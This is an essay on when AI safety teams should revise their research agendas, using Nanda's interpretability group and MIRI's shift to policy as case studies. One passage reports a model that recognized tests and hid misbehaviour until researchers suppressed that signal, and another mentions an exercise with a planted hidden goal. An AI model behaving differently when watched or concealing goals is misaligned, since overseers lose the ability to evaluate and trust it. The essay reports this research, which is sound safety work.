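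Part of the reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, which researchers hope will each correspond to a recognizable idea. The group spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how accurately a limited number of features could reproduce the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or what it would let them do.

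The group learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a detector built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better than a simpler one, and the prediction was mostly wrong. The tool was still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but they decided it didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it.

If the group had written a trigger in early 2024, it might well have chosen the wrong one, such as "continue as long as accuracy improves", which would have kept the work going. A trigger has to measure how well the method serves its purpose, so Nanda and colleagues now tie each project to a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal.

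They also set time limits, and try to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a new direction is working. When time runs out, the researchers should talk to someone outside the project. If they still haven't found a test on which their findings help, they may extend the work once, again with a fixed limit. These limits are for reviewing a single project and would be far too short for judging a threat model.

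Another reason was that simple methods were producing useful results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers used a simple technique to weaken the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this technique.

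The group kept working on model internals, and its simple detectors now help block misuse of Gemini. Even after the change, it released a new set of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety+Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied Interpretability Research* advertised jobs in a new subteam that would use interpretability techniques to make models in production safer. Nanda and colleagues did not retract their earlier research, and they acknowledge that the group still disagrees about how much of its work should be driven by curiosity alone.

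One commenter thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since "most people pivot quietly", but had doubted the old approach for years and thought its failure was foreseeable. Another objected that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will help are likely to miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of theirs. Someone replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps.

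*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability takes a lot of resources and, under the new approach, has to compete with methods that take fewer and never look inside the model. The research that survives will then be whatever scored well, even if it explains little. Nanda and colleagues agree that people can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal, but they think a test can reward understanding. In one test they cite, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find it. The objection probably holds for some basic questions that nobody can yet turn into a test. Nanda and colleagues accept that part of the field should pursue those questions, but say too many people already prefer to work on them.

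### MIRI's turn from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a small American nonprofit that worked for most of its history on how to build very capable AI safely. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

MIRI says its goal has always been to make the long-term future go well. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Around 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. The same mission has supported both building such AI quickly and halting it, so it can't help anyone choose between them. That choice depended on MIRI's threat model, its view of how AI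 could cause harm, so a threat model belongs among the parts of an agenda that a team writes down and changes only with care.

MIRI moved from research to policy slowly. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which made them think there was less time left for research. Politicians and the public were also more receptive than expected. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

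The announcement was right to list MIRI's earlier strategies with dates, quote Soares's verdict, and print a dissent by staff member Lisa Thiergart, who thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer run. But it also said that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team.

MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of how intelligent agents reason and make decisions, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce results in time. The leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own funding. In December, MIRI (2024) still referred readers to the January announcement for an overview of the changes.

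Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the process leading to the team's elimination had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same work, and he planned to do so with donations from readers. His project continued, but he lost his salary. If MIRI had set a date in January for deciding the team's future, he could at least have started looking for grants earlier.

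The change also slowed the rest of the organization. A member of the communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko, wrote that MIRI had looked quiet from outside in 2024 in large part because of the work of making the shift. MIRI (2025) reported that by December 2025 it had about seven people in communications, a team working on governance, and a small amount of alignment research. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve, compared with a projected $16 million a year earlier, and didn't know how many of its old donors would support the new work.

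Many readers who commented on the update from MIRI (2024) approved of it, but one wondered whether staff hired for technical skill could do policy work. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Under the 2025 appeal for funds, a commenter asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budget over several years. An employee replied that MIRI needed the flexibility to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively. Donors who trust MIRI's judgement may accept that, but researchers deciding whether to spend three years there need to know more. Asked later which projects had worked, the employee named the Agent Foundations team, which had left the year before, and a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

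Clara Collier, reviewing the book, made a different criticism, that MIRI has revised too little. She argued that its authors' core account of the danger hadn't changed although the technology had. Yudkowsky had once expected little from neural networks, which now dominate AI. The employee answered that the danger comes from how capable a system is and how hard it is to give it the right goals, so the type of AI never mattered much to the argument. That may be correct, but if a change of technology would not alter the threat model, its authors should say what would.

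### Too often or too rarely

An agenda that changes too often discourages long projects. If a team reviews its priorities every quarter and each review has a 25% chance of changing them, the priorities have a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of staying the same through a year-long project. In the earlier example, following the memo was worthwhile for the software team only if the founder's choice had at least a 56% chance of standing, so under similar stakes researchers would ignore this agenda. If each review had only a 10% chance of changing the priorities, they would have a 66% chance of lasting the year, and researchers could rely on them.

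A lead can review the evidence often, as long as the plan changes only when a trigger is met. Keeping to the triggers matters even more for a promise to outsiders, such as Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause, because outsiders can't attend the reviews.

In most of the documented cases, teams seem to have revised too late. Nanda's group thinks it could have learned much faster in 2024, and MIRI's researchers spent months in a process that ended their jobs. Nanda and colleagues also believe that researchers generally persist too long with unproductive work. But people who drop a good idea too early rarely find out, so the record probably understates that mistake. MIRI has changed its main focus roughly every four or five years, and it is hard to say whether any of the abandoned programmes would have succeeded with another five years.

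A lead can limit the harm of abandoning a line of work too early by recording what would justify reopening it. For sparse autoencoders, the note might be "return to this if a detector built on them beats a simple one on unfamiliar data". Someone outside the team may produce that result, and will know from the note to email the team.
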